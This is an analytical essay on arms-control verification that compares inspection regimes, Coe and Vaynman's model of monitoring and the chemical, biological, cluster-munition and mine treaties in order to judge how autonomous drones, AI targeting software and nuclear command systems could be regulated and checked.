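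The coding has problems. Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements of the 1970s among those with independent inspection, but Mayhew and colleagues explain that SALT relied only on "national technical means", each side's own satellites and other intelligence. Two other teams in the sprint analysed the same 99 verification mechanisms, but one says they come from 31 agreements and the other says 33. Counting new agreements also gives a treaty between two countries the same weight as one that nearly every state has joined. Still, the decline since the 1990s is too large for a few coding errors to explain.

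Among the 99 mechanisms, *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) found that the parties to agreements between two states inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among more states, an international body carried out the inspections in nearly half of cases. A rule on autonomous weapons would need many members, so it would probably need such a body too. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) adds that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

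### Do more dangerous weapons get stricter checks?

They do on average, but with many exceptions. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables in *Trust but Quantify*. They gave the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. They gave less to whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover, and the least to the inspectors' independence and provisions on national technical means.

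| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| New START (2010) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (1992) | Observation flights over other members' territory | 36.5 |
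| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. The sample has only 31 agreements, so a few unusual treaties can shift an average considerably. The scores also depend on weights that the team chose, and some scores look wrong. For example, the Antarctic Treaty lets observers visit any station at any time, yet it scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The sample also leaves out weapons that states didn't regulate at all because they found them too valuable or too hard to check.

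*Trust but Quantify* attributes the highest scores more to political symmetry than to the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to demand strict inspections of each other and similar ability to insist on them. Agreements among many states tended to have weaker verification, even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

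Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a more general explanation. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle save the money by negotiating the outcome that their weapons would have produced. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere, but the inspectors would also learn how to attack that state. Fear of cheating therefore can't be the whole reason that rivals arm instead of negotiating.

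In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

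Suppose that S is 10, G is 100 and k is 2. If an attempt has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the monitor must be able to detect at least 26 percent of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 10 percent, the monitor must be able to detect at least 78 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a weapon that a state can build quickly needs much closer monitoring.

Access also has an upper limit. More of it raises the detection rate but shows the monitoring state more of its rival's weaknesses, until it would rather attack than keep the deal. If that happened at a detection rate of 50 percent, the two states could agree on inspections for the slower weapon but not for the faster one. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that countries with relatively small nuclear forces find it harder to combine monitoring with security. If inspectors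 reveal where ten missiles are, a country with only a dozen loses far more than one with a thousand.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods:

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction for years. They reached no such deal on armies and air forces. Britain opposed the necessary inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.
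- Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him, while the CIA was using inspection teams to help plan his overthrow. The United States took his refusals as a sign of guilt.
- In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the future INF Treaty, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. About 30 American inspectors lived beside one Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

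The claim that fully open inspections would have prevented the 2003 Iraq war is hard to test, because the US government also wanted Saddam Hussein out of power. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is better evidence, because its negotiators made a deal possible by changing what inspectors could see.

It also casts doubt on Wan and colleagues' view that verification requires mutual trust. Inspections are most useful to states that don't trust each other. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make agreement possible. The Soviet Union accepted inspections under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government had concluded that its generals were using secrecy largely to hide incompetence.

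### Telling permitted uses from forbidden ones

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* adds two properties of the technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from civilian ones. If they are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If both use it widely, inspectors learn about many things the agreement doesn't cover.

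| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various forms of verification | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on each state's intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

They call the last combination the "dead zone". Drones entered it when cheap civilian models began to resemble military ones.

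The authors tested the theory on 24 technologies in 29 episodes, and coded 23 episodes as strongly supporting it and none as contradicting it. This coding seems a little too favorable. For example, the 23 include motor vehicles, which no treaty limits, but it is unclear that many governments ever wanted such a treaty. The dataset also excludes technologies that only serve as components of weapons, so the prediction that controls on military AI will fail is an extrapolation.

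Both theories apply differently to the three main uses of military AI in dispute:

| | Two-mode drone | AI targeting software | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | High if the enemy jams radio links | High, because it speeds up attacks | Low, since leaders want to keep control of a launch |
| What inspectors would need to see | Code and settings, continuously | Target files and what officers saw before approving them | Whether software can order a launch or strongly influence one |
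| What else they would learn | How to jam or hack the drone | What the force knows about its enemies, and how | How to block or fake a launch order |
| Can they tell permitted from forbidden use? | Not from outside | Not from outside | Not from outside |
| How widespread is the technology? | Very, in military and civilian drones | Very, in intelligence, logistics and business | Confined to a few systems, though the software may be ordinary |

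The drone is a slightly awkward fit for the idea of distinguishability, because a drone with a warhead is plainly military and the two uses that inspectors can't tell apart are both military. It also doesn't fit well with Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that arming takes time and has only a modest chance of success in any one period, because switching the drone's mode is almost instant.

Targeting software is probably the hardest case for verification. To find out whether an officer had enough information to reject a target, inspectors would need to see the intelligence file, which is what a force at war most wants to hide.

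Nuclear command systems have few uses and occupy few sites, which should make them easier to inspect under Vaynman and Volpe's theory. But no nuclear power would show a rival how its launch orders travel. Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons may survive without inspections because neither government has much reason to break it. Coe and Vaynman leave such cases out of their model, since a state that doesn't want a weapon will forgo it without a deal.

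For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession, even though other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records of attacks also apply to behaviour, and they reduce what a state has to reveal, much as the narrower INF inspections did.

### Chemical inspectors and biological promises

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both ban a class of weapon that a state could develop under cover of a civilian industry. The chemical convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent organisation in The Hague with about 100 inspectors. They visit chemical plants and, until the work ended in 2023, also checked the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The biological convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to exchange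 annual reports, but nobody verifies them.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. Governments then spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It said the inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. If so, the inspections met neither of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

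Vaynman and Volpe's scores don't explain why the two conventions turned out so differently. Vaynman and Volpe rate modern chemical and biological technology the same, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and difficulty telling the two apart. Yet they put only biological technology in the dead zone. The quantity of agent needed probably matters more. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and inspectors can look for the plants, the raw materials and the filled shells. A laboratory can grow a biological agent from a tiny sample with equipment that also makes vaccines, so a weapons programme doesn't need a stockpile that inspectors could find.

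The two-mode drone is like a biological weapon in this respect, because its owner does not need to stockpile the forbidden software. Training a very large AI model is closer to the case of chemical weapons, because inspectors could count the chips.

Investigations after an attack show the same difference. A laboratory can find traces of sarin in soil or blood, but investigators can't tell from the place where a bomb fell whether a person ordered the strike.

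Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules would need rewriting for AI. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but the inspected state may protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off its computers, which AI inspectors would need to examine. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states avoid accusing a violator that has a powerful ally. They propose inspections that start automatically when monitoring of computing power finds an anomaly. Such inspections could help with data centres but not with drones.

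They also note that inspectors at international agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chemical weapons inspectors' procedures have changed little since 1997, but AI inspectors would have to revise theirs at least every couple of years.

### Usefulness and reciprocity

Many states complied with the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors partly because they saw little military use for such weapons. Lamberth and Scharre consider this kind of judgement central to arms control, with states weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than chemical weapons, but states have banned chemical weapons much more successfully because these are less useful. An article in War on the Rocks argues that verification "cannot manufacture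 a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

Whether restraint is feasible depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply and check one another, and how many of them have to agree. Most of these factors make restraint harder for the drone. Dozens of countries can build one, and a force might break the rule by accident if its software failed. An accident can end the other side's restraint too. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain held back from bombing each other's cities until German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint collapsed.

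Lamberth and Scharre argue that reciprocity matters more than a rule's legal status. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. An army whose enemy uses autonomous drones is therefore unlikely to keep asking its own operators for approval, even if it has signed an agreement to do so.

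They also find that complete bans hold better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. This favours banning the drone's second mode over limiting its area and duration. But a ban's wording has to anticipate how the technology will develop. States banned gas projectiles before the First World War, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

Timing also matters. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armed forces depended on them. The chance to do the same for autonomous drones is shrinking, because Ukraine has already used them and, according to Ukrainian investigators, so has Russia. A rule for nuclear command has better prospects, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and none is known to have handed the decision to use them to software.

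### A treaty outside the CCW

States can also negotiate without the governments that block them. In November 2006, twenty years before the deadlock over autonomous weapons, states at a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and 46 of them promised in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

Wan and colleagues identify four ways the process that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions differed from the CCW. The governments committed to a goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting so that no state had a veto, and included civil society groups. They adopted the convention in May 2008. Wan and colleagues say 111 states signed it, but the UN's treaty records list 108 signatories, so 111 probably refers to a later count of full members. The United States, Russia and China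 never joined.

The convention has no inspectors, but members must destroy their stocks and report on their progress. By the end of 2023, they had reported destroying all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions.

The convention's effect on states that haven't joined is less certain. Wan and colleagues say that it imposed "real reputational costs" on users but don't measure them. Some evidence supports this claim. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them and cited the political climate among its reasons. When the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, allies including Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves from the decision. But the shipments went ahead, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in the war.

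### States that left

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Five of Russia's neighbours then left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which states had also negotiated outside the CCW. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. The five states argued that they couldn't give up a weapon that Russia, which had never joined the treaty, was using on a large scale in Ukraine.

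Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the mine treaty, a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and other members objected that the treaty doesn't allow this. The restriction on wartime withdrawal was meant to hold members to the ban when they would be most tempted to abandon it, but it has no means of enforcement.

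This record can be read as a success. More than 150 states remain in the mine treaty, only one has left the cluster munitions convention, and the countries that withdrew did so openly and with notice. Lamberth and Scharre, writing before the withdrawals, counted both bans among the successful ones. But most members have found the promise easy to keep because they didn't expect to need the weapons. The states that withdrew did expect to need them, as Morrow's findings on reciprocity would lead us to expect.

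The second reading applies better to autonomous weapons. Drones have become more important than mines in the war in Ukraine, and jamming makes autonomous drones attractive to both armies. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could commit a large group of states and make it more embarrassing for others to use these weapons. It probably wouldn't restrain Russia, and Russia's neighbours might refuse to join or might leave later.

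Such a treaty would also lack the evidence that made self-reporting credible for cluster munitions. Observers can watch a government destroy its shells, but they can't confirm that it has deleted every copy of the second mode. The members would do better to require sealed records of their own attacks and set up a body that could check them. They could do both without the consent of Russia or the United States.
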